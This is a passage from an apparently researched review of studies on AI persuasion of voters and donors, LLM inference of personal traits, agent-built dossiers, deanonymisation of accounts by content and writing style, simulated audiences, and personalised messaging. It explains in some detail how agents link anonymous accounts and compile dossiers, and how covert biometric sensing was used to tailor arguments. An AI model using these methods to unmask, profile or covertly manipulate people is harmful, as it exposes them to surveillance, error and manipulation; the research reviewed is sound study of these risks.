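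In these trials, a chatbot version's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on action, and the correlations between the two were near zero. In the first trial, instructing the model to inform people about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other prompts, but they raised signing by 12 and 13 points respectively. How much people felt they had learned from each version was strongly correlated with its effect on attitudes (0.87) but not with its effect on signing (−0.15). In the second trial, helping people plan when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6.

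These correlations compare averages across versions of the system, so people whose minds changed may still have been more likely to sign than people whose minds didn't. But the correlations mean that a campaign can't use the debaters' experiments, which measured only opinions, to learn which persuader would get more people to act.

### Chatbots before three elections

Persuading people about a national leader is harder than persuading them about a policy or a petition. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to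 them and explained why. A random half then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Harris, and the other half with a model arguing for Trump. The model had each person's starting preference and could search the web. Similar experiments followed with 1,530 Canadians, on Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles, on Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

After the chats, Americans who had talked to the pro-Trump model were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris model. Under the standard instructions, the gaps were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. None of these experiments had a neutral control group, so each figure is the gap between two groups that models had pushed in opposite directions. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved opinion by about 1.5 points in the United States and 5 in the other two countries.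 These halved figures are more comparable to the 13 points in the policy experiments.

American voters had largely made up their minds. Together, their starting preference and the model they talked to explained 94% of the variation in their final preferences, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, suggests that the subject matters more than the country. Strong opponents who talked to a model arguing for the measure moved 14.8 points towards it relative to a control group. That part of the experiment had only 99 people, so the true effect could be from 6 to 24 points.

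As in the policy experiments, substance worked better than style. In the US, the gap was about 3.8 points when the chat was about policy and about 2 when it was about the candidates' character, though this difference was barely statistically significant. When Lin and colleagues told the models not to use facts, the gap fell to 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. The models sometimes got facts wrong, and according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press summary of the study, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

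The chats also changed how people said they would vote. The share intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a chat with the pro-Harris model than after one with the pro-Trump model, and in Canada the equivalent difference for Carney was 8.4 points. These are survey answers, and nobody checked how participants actually voted.

The best-known claim about the study is that chatbots persuade voters more than political adverts do. Bailey and Torres (2025) note in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of adverts tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. But this result comes from one model talking to people who opposed its candidate, and because there was no control group, some of the change may have had nothing to do with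 the model's arguments. Adverts also take far less of a viewer's time, and campaigns can show them to people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

It is also unclear how guarded the participants were. Nature Asia states that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But Lin and colleagues write in their methods that they told American participants before the chat that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and revealed its instructions only afterwards. People who know they are talking to a campaign's chatbot may be harder to persuade.

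### How long the effects last

More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Based on each person's change of preference during the session, Lin and colleagues estimated that about a third of the change remained, or a quarter if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view. This method counts every change during the session, including any that the model's arguments didn't cause. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. By that measure, 26% of the original gap remained, or about 0.75 points, a difference that could be due to chance. An effect that small is hard to detect with fewer than 2,000 people.

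The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policy positions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, which left the models 1.5 points ahead. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but participants were equally likely to return whether they had talked to a model or a human.

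These results make it less likely that participants only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months. They also count against the idea that the effect of a rapid stream of claims is shallow and fades sooner than that of a slower human conversation. About 14% of the models' initial effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', though both figures are uncertain.

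About four and a half months after the Save the Children experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate any part of it. Neither the earlier conversations with the model nor those with the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

In the 2025 trials, too, more than half of a conversation's effect had faded after one month. The estimates come from different trials, so they cannot be joined into a single curve, but they all show that most of the effect fades. A campaign would therefore gain little in an autumn election from a single chat in the spring, and could gain much more from one in the final week. A chatbot could also talk to the same person many times, but researchers do not yet know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

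## Inferring traits, identity and likely reactions from text

Anyone who wants to influence or watch particular people first has to find out about them, and much of what they need is in text those people have written. Participants in a persuasion trial, by contrast, have agreed to take part and already stated an opinion. Profile inference means working out someone's traits, such as their age, job or health, from what they write. Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous account to a real identity or to another account. A simulated audience is a set of model-generated stand-ins used to predict how real people would react to a message. An operator can use the results to tailor messages, and an employer or government can use them to put people on a watch list.

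### What a person is like

People often reveal traits in their writing without stating them. Someone who complains about a particular tram line and recalls where they were during a famous football final has narrowed down their city and age. Researchers trained programs to guess such traits from text long before language models existed, but those programs usually needed labelled examples for each trait. A language model's training text already includes material about tram lines and football finals, so the model can guess many traits with no further training.

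*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) drew attention to this ability by giving models the comments of real Reddit users and asking for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes a 2025 system called AutoProfiler, in which four cooperating agents extracted sensitive traits from anonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. These studies used different data, so the figures do not measure progress between 2023 and 2025. Average accuracy also mixes easy traits with hard ones, since a random guess gets a person's sex right about half the time but almost never gets their city right. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that researchers also have little real material to test on.

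Models can now draw on private phone data as well as public posts. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app that requests access to photos, calendar, contacts and location, as many ordinary apps do. For each of the 465 people who installed it, the app sent a language model their current location and up to ten photos, 5,000 contacts and 5,000 calendar entries. A contact list alone can be revealing, because people often use the employer field to note where they met someone, such as the name of a dating app. Radway and colleagues report that the model's inferences were often invasive and accurate, and extended to users' friends and family. After seeing the inferences, participants became less willing to share such data. A data broker with more computing power and the full photo library could presumably infer more.

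A chatbot can also ask people questions, though they may lie in reply. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describes games that tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. The roughly 16,000 players had an incentive to withhold information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen calls the models "superhuman" at extracting secrets but gives no success rates for models or people, so the size of the models' lead is unclear. If the finding holds up, a person who is careful about what they post could still reveal a lot in conversation.

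### From a name to a dossier

An operator who knows a person's name can use an agent to collect other information about that person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from publicly searchable online sources. They tested it on consenting volunteers and compared it with professional investigators. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 gives the detailed figures in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026).

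Three experienced investigators and the agent each researched seven volunteers and answered 88 questions set in advance. The investigators, who could use their usual professional tools, including AI, scored 55% on average after about four hours, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and, when allowed to continue, 78% for $70. Seven people is a small sample, and investigators who could make telephone calls or visit a neighbourhood would do better than these did from a desk. But the agent would still be far cheaper even if its results were much less favourable.

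The team also produced full dossiers on about 140 people, at about $100 each. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and a dozen photographs. The 89 volunteers who read their own dossier rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought it could seriously harm them or someone close to them. In one case the agent combined the dates of two relationships and exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought well hidden. In another it worked out a home address that the volunteer believed was nowhere online.

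Nearly all of the dossiers (97%) contained at least one error. The agent mistook a family cat with its own Facebook account for a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly accused someone else of exaggerating their achievements. Volunteers judged 13% of the false statements they assessed capable of causing serious harm. A campaign that gets a detail wrong only wastes a message, but an employer or police force may act on the error. Readers who have just checked several true statements in a dossier are also likely to believe a false one.

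Planting false information gave one volunteer little protection. The volunteer changed their birth year and home town on social media, adjusted the dates of an internship, and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent noted in its dossier that the volunteer was deliberately obscuring personal details. Checking the invented girlfriend used about 5% of its budget. This is one volunteer's result, so other people's decoys might work better.

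Until now, the cost of an investigation had protected most people. Volunteers estimated that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile their dossier, which would cost roughly $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Few people would pay that much to learn about an ordinary employee or voter, but many more might pay $100.

### Who is behind an account

Deanonymisation works the other way, from a set of posts to a name. It is hard to test because researchers need to know who wrote the posts, and people who hide their identity don't tell them. Lermen and colleagues got around this in two ways. They found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then removed the links, names and other direct identifiers from the forum profiles. They also split each Reddit user's posts into two halves, as if they came from two accounts, so they knew which halves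 belonged together.

Recall is the share of people with a true match whom the system correctly identifies. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. A system can raise its precision by guessing only when it is confident, but this lowers its recall.

In the most realistic test, an agent received a description drawn from someone's posts and searched the open web for that person. It named 226 of 338 Hacker News users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to guess for the rest, giving a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Among two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall ranged from 25% to 52% and precision from 72% to 90%.

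People who link to their own LinkedIn page probably weren't trying hard to stay anonymous, and what is left of their profile may be unusually revealing. So the researchers also ran the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing their identities. Of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent offered a name for 11. The researchers compared the transcripts with the scientists' public records and judged nine of the names correct, but could not confirm them. Nine of 33 is 27%, well below 67%, but Anthropic had tried to keep these scientists anonymous.

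### Matching accounts in bulk

An agent that searches the web for each person is slow, so the team also built a system to match two large collections of profiles. First, a model summarises each person's posts as a list of revealing details. The system converts these summaries into numbers and runs a fast search for the most similar candidates. A reasoning model then compares the leading candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system gives each match a confidence score, so the operator can choose how strict the matching should be.

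Lermen and colleagues compared this with a well-known method from before language models. Narayanan and Shmatikov had used it to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, giving the most weight to rare films that two profiles shared. Lermen and colleagues adapted it to use skills, employers, cities and schools instead of films. The systems had to find the right Hacker News account for each of 987 LinkedIn profiles from about 89,000 candidates.

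| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, matching rare attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Summaries and similarity search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, with a reasoning model comparing the top 100 | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step helps most when high precision is required. It raises recall tenfold at 99% precision but only doubles it at 90%. The older method was at a disadvantage here because its inventors designed it for tables of ratings, not loose descriptions of a career. A fairer comparison gave both methods the same list of films and opinions, taken from 9,781 Reddit users' posts in different film forums. The older method still found nobody at 99% precision, while the new one found 2.8% of users at that precision and 8.5% at 90%. Most of these users had very little to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned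 just one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

Longer histories gave the system more information. The researchers split each Reddit user's comments into two halves separated by a one-year gap, and the full system matched the halves for about a third of 5,000 users at 99% precision. This test resembles the case of someone who abandons an account and starts a new one under a different name.

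### More candidates, fewer true matches

The task gets harder slowly as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000, or about seven points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continues, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The projection from the Reddit data is lower, at about 35% with a million. Nobody tested pools that large, and Lermen and colleagues advise reading the projections with large margins of error.

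A bigger obstacle for anyone searching in bulk is that most accounts may have no match at all. In the tests above, every person had one. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the precision when only some do:

*precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)*

Here *π* is the share of accounts that have a true match among the candidates. Of those accounts, the system matches a share *T* correctly and a share *M* to the wrong person. *F* is the share of accounts without a match for which it names someone anyway. For a hypothetical system with *T* = 50%, *M* = 2% and *F* = 1%, 96% of guesses are right if every account has a match. If only one account in a hundred has a match, 33% are right, because wrong guesses about the many unmatched accounts outnumber the correct matches. At that rate, an agency searching a whole forum for its own employees would accuse about two innocent people for each employee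 it found.

The operator can respond by accepting only the most certain matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their system would still find about 9% of matchable users, with 90% of its matches correct. The evidence for this estimate is weak, because the system would have to wrongly match at most about one in a million of the accounts without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors in 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and fewer than 2% of the matches would then be correct. The evidence is therefore much stronger for using the system to check a short list of suspects than to search a whole platform.

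AI companies may find it hard to prevent such use, since each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or comparing. Limiting how much user data outsiders can download in bulk may prevent more of it.

### Writing style

Lermen and colleagues' system relies mainly on what people write about. A careful author may give away no personal facts and still have recognisable habits of phrasing. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a model could identify journalists from their style. On its own, GPT-4.1 tended to label any two articles as different, so the program gives it the articles along with measurements of features such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary.

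The system did fairly well at judging whether a particular journalist had written an article when half of the test articles were by that journalist. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.83 with 500 earlier articles to compare and 0.67 with only ten. A simple comparison of the articles' content scored 0.50. When the system had to tell apart ten possible authors, its score fell to 0.36.

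Without a suspect, the system mostly failed. It never named the right author using web search alone. With a prepared database of journalists, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time, and the true author was among its top three guesses 15.6% of the time. These figures may understate the risk for other writers, such as bloggers, because news articles are hard to attribute after editors make them sound alike, and because GPT-4.1 is well behind the models of late 2026.

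Authors can also hide their style. When a model rewrote an article with instructions to remove the features that had given its author away, the score for checking a single suspect fell from 0.83 to 0.56, not far above chance. Plain paraphrasing lowered it only to 0.76. In the search without a suspect, the targeted rewriting left the true author in the top three only 1.2% of the time. However, rewriting would do little against a system that matches facts. A whistleblower who disguises their prose but mentions the meeting they attended could still be identified by that detail, which is a stronger clue than style.

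### How people would react

An operator can create a simulated audience by describing a person to a model, showing it a message, and asking how that person would respond. Averaging the answers for a thousand descriptions that together match a country's population gives a quick, simulated opinion poll. A digital twin simulates one particular person, using that person's own answers or writing. An operator could use either to test hundreds of messages in an afternoon without any real person seeing the ones that fail.

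Two studies from 2024 suggested that language models could predict how people respond. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which then answered a long social survey in each person's place. The simulations matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict 476 effects measured in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85.

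The 85% in the first study is partly due to the many survey questions that most people of a similar background answer the same way. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached 71% on the same measure, so the two-hour interview added 14 percentage points. Guessing the common answer does not help an operator who wants to know how one person differs from their neighbours.

Peng and colleagues later tested this more directly in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built digital twins of Americans who had already answered hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. Detailed personal data made the twins somewhat better at ranking people relative to one another, but hardly improved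 predictions of a person's exact answer or the group's average.

These results are compatible because a group average is much easier to predict than one person's response. Suppose people's ratings of a message have a standard deviation of 25 points. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation (0.2 squared), so even the best predictions from the twins would typically be off by 24.5 points for any one person. But if these errors are independent, they largely cancel in an average, and the typical error for the average of 1,000 people is only about 0.8 points (24.5 divided by the square root of 1,000).

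Averaging more simulations does not remove an error they all share. If a model estimates that everyone is five points more liberal than they are, the simulated average will also be five points too liberal. Such an error may cancel when an operator compares two messages, if it affects both equally. This is one reason a model could predict the results of experiments well while getting the level of opinion wrong. The error does not cancel if the model misjudges a whole type of message, as Chen, Chen and Li's simulated Reddit users did with emotional appeals.

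Predicted reactions are harder to verify than inferred traits or identities. A volunteer can confirm a home address, but nobody can observe how someone who read a message would have felt at that moment without it. Trials therefore compare groups of people who did and didn't receive the message. If an operator claims to know which individuals a message will persuade, researchers can check that claim only on average, across many people with similar predictions.

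The 2025 British trials provide direct evidence that using a reward model to choose drafts by predicted reaction can make messages more persuasive to real people, at least with open models. But the reward model was trained on measured changes in real people's opinions, so its success doesn't show whether simulating an audience by describing people to an ordinary chatbot would also work.

Park, Hewitt and Peng and their colleagues compared predictions with what people did, but did not use simulation to choose messages and then test the winners on new people. A high correlation across many different experiments does not show that simulation can pick the best message, because it is easier to predict that a strong treatment will beat a weak one than to rank ten competent drafts of the same appeal, which may differ by a point or less. The models that Chen, Chen and Li tested on pairs of replies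 did only a little better than guessing. A simulated audience that unreliable could help a campaign discard some weaker drafts, but the campaign would still need real people to find the best one.

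## Tailoring messages to the individual

An operator who has a profile of someone can have a model adapt its messages to that person. Researchers call this personalisation, or microtargeting when political campaigns do it. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) gives the usual argument for it, which is that a message matched to someone's traits feels more relevant and prompts them to relate it to their own life. A model can write a version for every reader, whereas campaigns could produce only a few when people had to write each one by hand. Researchers disagree about how much tailoring helps, partly because studies differ widely in what they compare tailored messages with.

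### How personal data enters a message

The simplest way to use personal data is to put it in the prompt. In the 2025 British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial score on the issue and their written explanation of it.

The team also fine-tuned models on earlier conversations together with the score, the explanation and nine further facts about the person, such as age, gender and political party, so that a model could learn which arguments had worked on whom. Finally, they built a personalised reward model, which used the same data to score draft replies.

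Averaged across the three methods, personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for each method and never exceeded one point. It made the average conversation about 5% more persuasive, and was about a fifth of the gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence. But an operator who already holds the data can add it to a prompt at almost no cost, so even this small gain may be worthwhile.

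### What the 81% rise in odds compares

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) report a much larger figure in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans take part in short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. A computer randomly gave each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

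When GPT-4 had personal data, the odds that people agreed more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than when the opponent was a human without such data. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Isolating the second effect requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1, and a 30% chance is odds of about 0.43. If *p* is the starting chance and *r* is the number by which the odds are multiplied (1.812 for a rise of 81.2%), then:

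*new chance = rp / (1 − p + rp)*

In this experiment, the chance is the chance of finishing above a given point on the agreement scale. The table shows the formula applied to the 81.2% rise and to the smaller rise that Salvi and colleagues estimate for personal data alone.

| Starting chance | After an 81.2% rise in odds (GPT-4 with data, compared with a human) | After a 48.7% rise in odds (GPT-4 with data, compared with GPT-4 without) |
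|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 30% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 64% | 60% |

An 81% rise in the odds of persuasion means that the number of people persuaded rose by much less than 81%. Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the two were equally persuasive. That doesn't mean 64.4% of participants changed their minds.

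The 48.7% estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 as statistically significant, but they had miscalculated the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if personal data had no effect. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) changes the value from 0.04 to 0.07 and states that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation helped.

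With only 150 debates for each version of GPT-4, the benefit of personal data could be large or close to zero. The original claim was easy to believe because GPT-4 clearly beat human opponents when it had the data and did not clearly beat them without it. But the result without data was imprecise, with GPT-4's odds 21.9% above the human baseline and an interval from −16.2% to 77.3%.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

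*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 people in total and concludes that personalised messages were more influential than non-personalised ones. In the first two studies, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for a quiet, reserved person. Participants saw both, rated on an 11-point scale which advert they found more effective, and took a personality test.

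In the larger of these studies, with 471 people, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted than average had a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the advert written for extraverts. The figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness and 0.16 for openness to experience, while agreeableness made no difference. The preferences largely persisted when participants knew that an AI had written the adverts for particular personalities.

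A one-line prompt is evidently enough for a model to write for a personality type. But an advert written for the opposite personality is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of personalisation. If a matched advert did two points better than a generic one and a mismatched advert did two points worse, this design would show a gap of four points, half of it due to the mismatch. Participants also saw the adverts side by side, which makes differences in style easier to notice than they would be in a feed on a phone.

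Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, used real political adverts from Facebook. People rated an advert as more persuasive when its text suited their level of openness. This study also measured how people rated the adverts, not whether their political views changed.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared adverts by a model and by human experts, all written for people high in openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants chose the model's adverts 51.1% of the time, a difference from the human ones that could be due to chance. Since both sets were tailored, the experiment didn't test whether personalising the adverts helped. A second experiment, with 800 people, replaced the personality matching with general appeals, for example to authority or popularity. Participants chose the model's adverts 59.1%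 of the time, which shows that a model can outdo human experts without knowing anything about the reader. The larger lead may not come from dropping the personality matching, because the second experiment also used different adverts, with images.

Researchers have found much less benefit when comparing a model's tailored messages with its own generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defend their experiment with 8,587 people, in which a model wrote political messages based on participants' demographic details. The model received up to nine attributes, according to Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than generic ones. Hackenburg and Margetts tested one model and one way of prompting it. They don't rule out that personalisation can work, and suggest that their result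 may be a lower bound on its effect.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages did no better than generic ones. They ran two preregistered experiments, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on political topics in schools. GPT-4 received fuller profiles, covering each person's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home town, party and ideology, and was told not to mention any of these details openly. Most versions of the system moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain of half a point, like the one in the British trials.

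They also had a model summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in wording, but their summaries overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had made much the same argument to everyone but presented it differently to each reader, which may be why the profiles added so little.

### When the profile is wrong

Errors in a profile could make a tailored message worse than a generic one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with donation appeals in two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six social media posts for six cancer charities and could keep a 10-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. People wrote some of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the others. Each post targeted a general audience, people with the participant's own combination of age, gender, politics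 and religiosity, or people with the opposite combination. A young, left-leaning woman with no religion might see an appeal meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man.

In the first experiment, wrongly targeted posts raised slightly less money, while correctly targeted posts raised no more than generic ones. When the researchers analysed how donors divided the money they gave away, targeting no longer had a statistically significant overall effect, although correctly targeted posts still received a larger share than wrongly targeted ones. In the second experiment, a correctly targeted post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly targeted one. Correct targeting therefore raised an extra quarter of a cent per post, while wrong targeting raised about as much as no targeting.

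These averages combine posts by people and by GPT-4.5, and the model may have contributed little to the gain in the second experiment. Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, in which tailoring hadn't clearly helped. They replaced the human writers, who had training in behavioural science and had written for audiences unlike themselves, with members of the public writing for people like themselves. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match explains the better result. However, they found no reliable difference between people and the model in how much tailoring helped, so the gain may not have been limited to the human posts.

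Readers' ratings of the model's posts suggest that wrong targeting reduces persuasiveness more than correct targeting increases it. In the second experiment, they rated the persuasiveness of its generic posts at 4.94 on a seven-point scale, its correctly targeted posts at 4.93, and its wrongly targeted posts at 4.55.

An operator who has to guess people's traits therefore risks making messages less effective. Suppose a correct profile adds one point to a message's effect and a wrong one subtracts three. Tailoring then increases the average effect only if more than three in four profiles are correct. But the wrong profiles in these experiments were close to the worst case, because they reversed almost everything. If a system guessed each of four traits correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, 52% of its profiles would be entirely correct and only about one in 2,000 would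 be wrong on all four traits. Caffier and colleagues did not test profiles with just one wrong trait, which would be the most common error.

### Personalised adverts on a live platform

In all of these experiments, researchers made sure that the intended person saw the message, but on social media the platform decides who sees an advert. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran adverts for a newspaper's travel article on the platforms of Meta, the owner of Facebook, aimed at four British audiences: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. For each audience, they tested a generic advert and three that language models had tailored by adapting the tone, introducing a theme that might appeal to the group (such as nostalgia for older people), or emphasising parts of the article that might interest it.

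The table shows the percentage of people reached by each advert who liked, shared, saved or commented on it. The last column shows which version people from the same audience most often chose as personally appealing in a separate survey.

| Audience | Generic | Adapted tone | Added theme | Selected emphasis | Survey favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 | Generic |
| Men | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 | Generic |
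| Aged 18–24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 | Generic |
| Aged 55 and over | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 | Added theme |

None of the three kinds of tailoring reliably increased engagement overall. The clearest effect was that adapting the tone reduced engagement among older adults. Each of these adverts reached only 515 to 816 people, so the study could have missed gains of a few points.

The survey of 200 people from each audience did not predict these results. Men and women both chose the generic advert most often, at 41.8%, but it did no better than the others on the platform. Asked which advert would most appeal to people like them, older adults most often chose the one with the adapted tone, which had the lowest engagement.

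The live test used Meta's testing tool, which divides the audience into separate groups. Within each group, Meta's algorithm then chooses whom to show the advert to, based on who seems likely to respond, so the test was not a true randomised trial. The engagement figures reflect both the advert and Meta's choice of audience. An advertiser would get this combined effect in practice, but the figures don't isolate the effect of the words on a reader.

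El Fraihi and colleagues separately studied how Meta chooses who sees an advert by running adverts with no instructions about whom to reach. The audience for an advert with only a picture was 62.7% male. Adding text in a tone meant for women reduced that to 54.4%. Text emphasising parts of the article meant for young adults raised the share of viewers aged 18 to 24 from 40.9% to 49.1%. But text with a tone or theme meant for older adults reduced their share from 14.1% to about 8%. Personalised wording can change who sees a message even when it doesn't make the message more persuasive, though not always in the way the advertiser wants.

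### Heart rate and pupil size

A profile normally stays the same throughout a conversation, but a watch or headset could give a model data on how someone's body is responding to each argument. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people recruited through university channels, who wore a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the model received figures on how much these signals had varied while the person listened and replied, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

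While the sensing was hidden, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Once they knew about the sensing, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. But disclosure always came halfway through the session, so fatigue or familiarity with the chatbot could also have reduced the difference.

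Sensing was also associated with an extra shift in opinion of 0.57 points on the seven-point agreement scale across all four conversations (interval 0.06 to 1.07). Participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). Wei and colleagues estimate that sensing multiplied the odds of such a move by 3.20, although the share of conversations with one roughly doubled.

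On a scale from 0 to 100, the extra shift would be about 9.5 points, more than 20 times the average gain from personal data in the British trials. The study had 24 participants, and the interval runs from about 1 to 18 points. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it. The bodily signals may have contributed little to the effect, because Wei and colleagues always switched the signals and the instructions to adapt on and off together. With both on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of the person's heart rate.

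In a preliminary test, four judges compared replies written with and without the signals and the instructions. They noticed adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the signals. The signals therefore affected what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that it read people's emotions correctly. A trial could test whether accurate readings matter by giving some participants' chatbots the same instructions but another person's signals.

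### Why the results disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different baselines. The 81.2% rise in odds is relative to human opponents, and Matz and colleagues' first studies compared adverts for opposite personalities. Neither result contradicts the finding that giving the same model a profile adds less than a point to its persuasive effect.

That finding is compatible even with Salvi and colleagues' estimate for personal data alone, the result it comes closest to contradicting. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points is about 0.017 standard deviations. A standard conversion gives a rise in odds of about 3%, which is near the bottom of Salvi and colleagues' interval but inside it. The British estimate is far more precise and deserves more weight.

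A weak generic message could also make tailoring look more useful. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and when it had no personal data, its opponents tended to harden their views. The British models had many more turns and moved opinion a lot without a profile, which left less room for tailoring to help. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Argyle and colleagues' generic message moved attitudes by only a few points and tailoring still didn't detectably improve on it.

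It is also unclear whether thin profiles explain the weak results. Richer data might help, since age, gender and party are poor guides to which argument will convince someone. But Salvi and colleagues used just six such facts and have one of the largest estimates, while the British models had each person's own reasons for their opinion and gained less than a point. Those reasons may have added little because people tend to reveal them in conversation anyway. Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, found no benefit from profiles in single messages, where they might be expected to matter more because the model can't learn about the reader through conversation.

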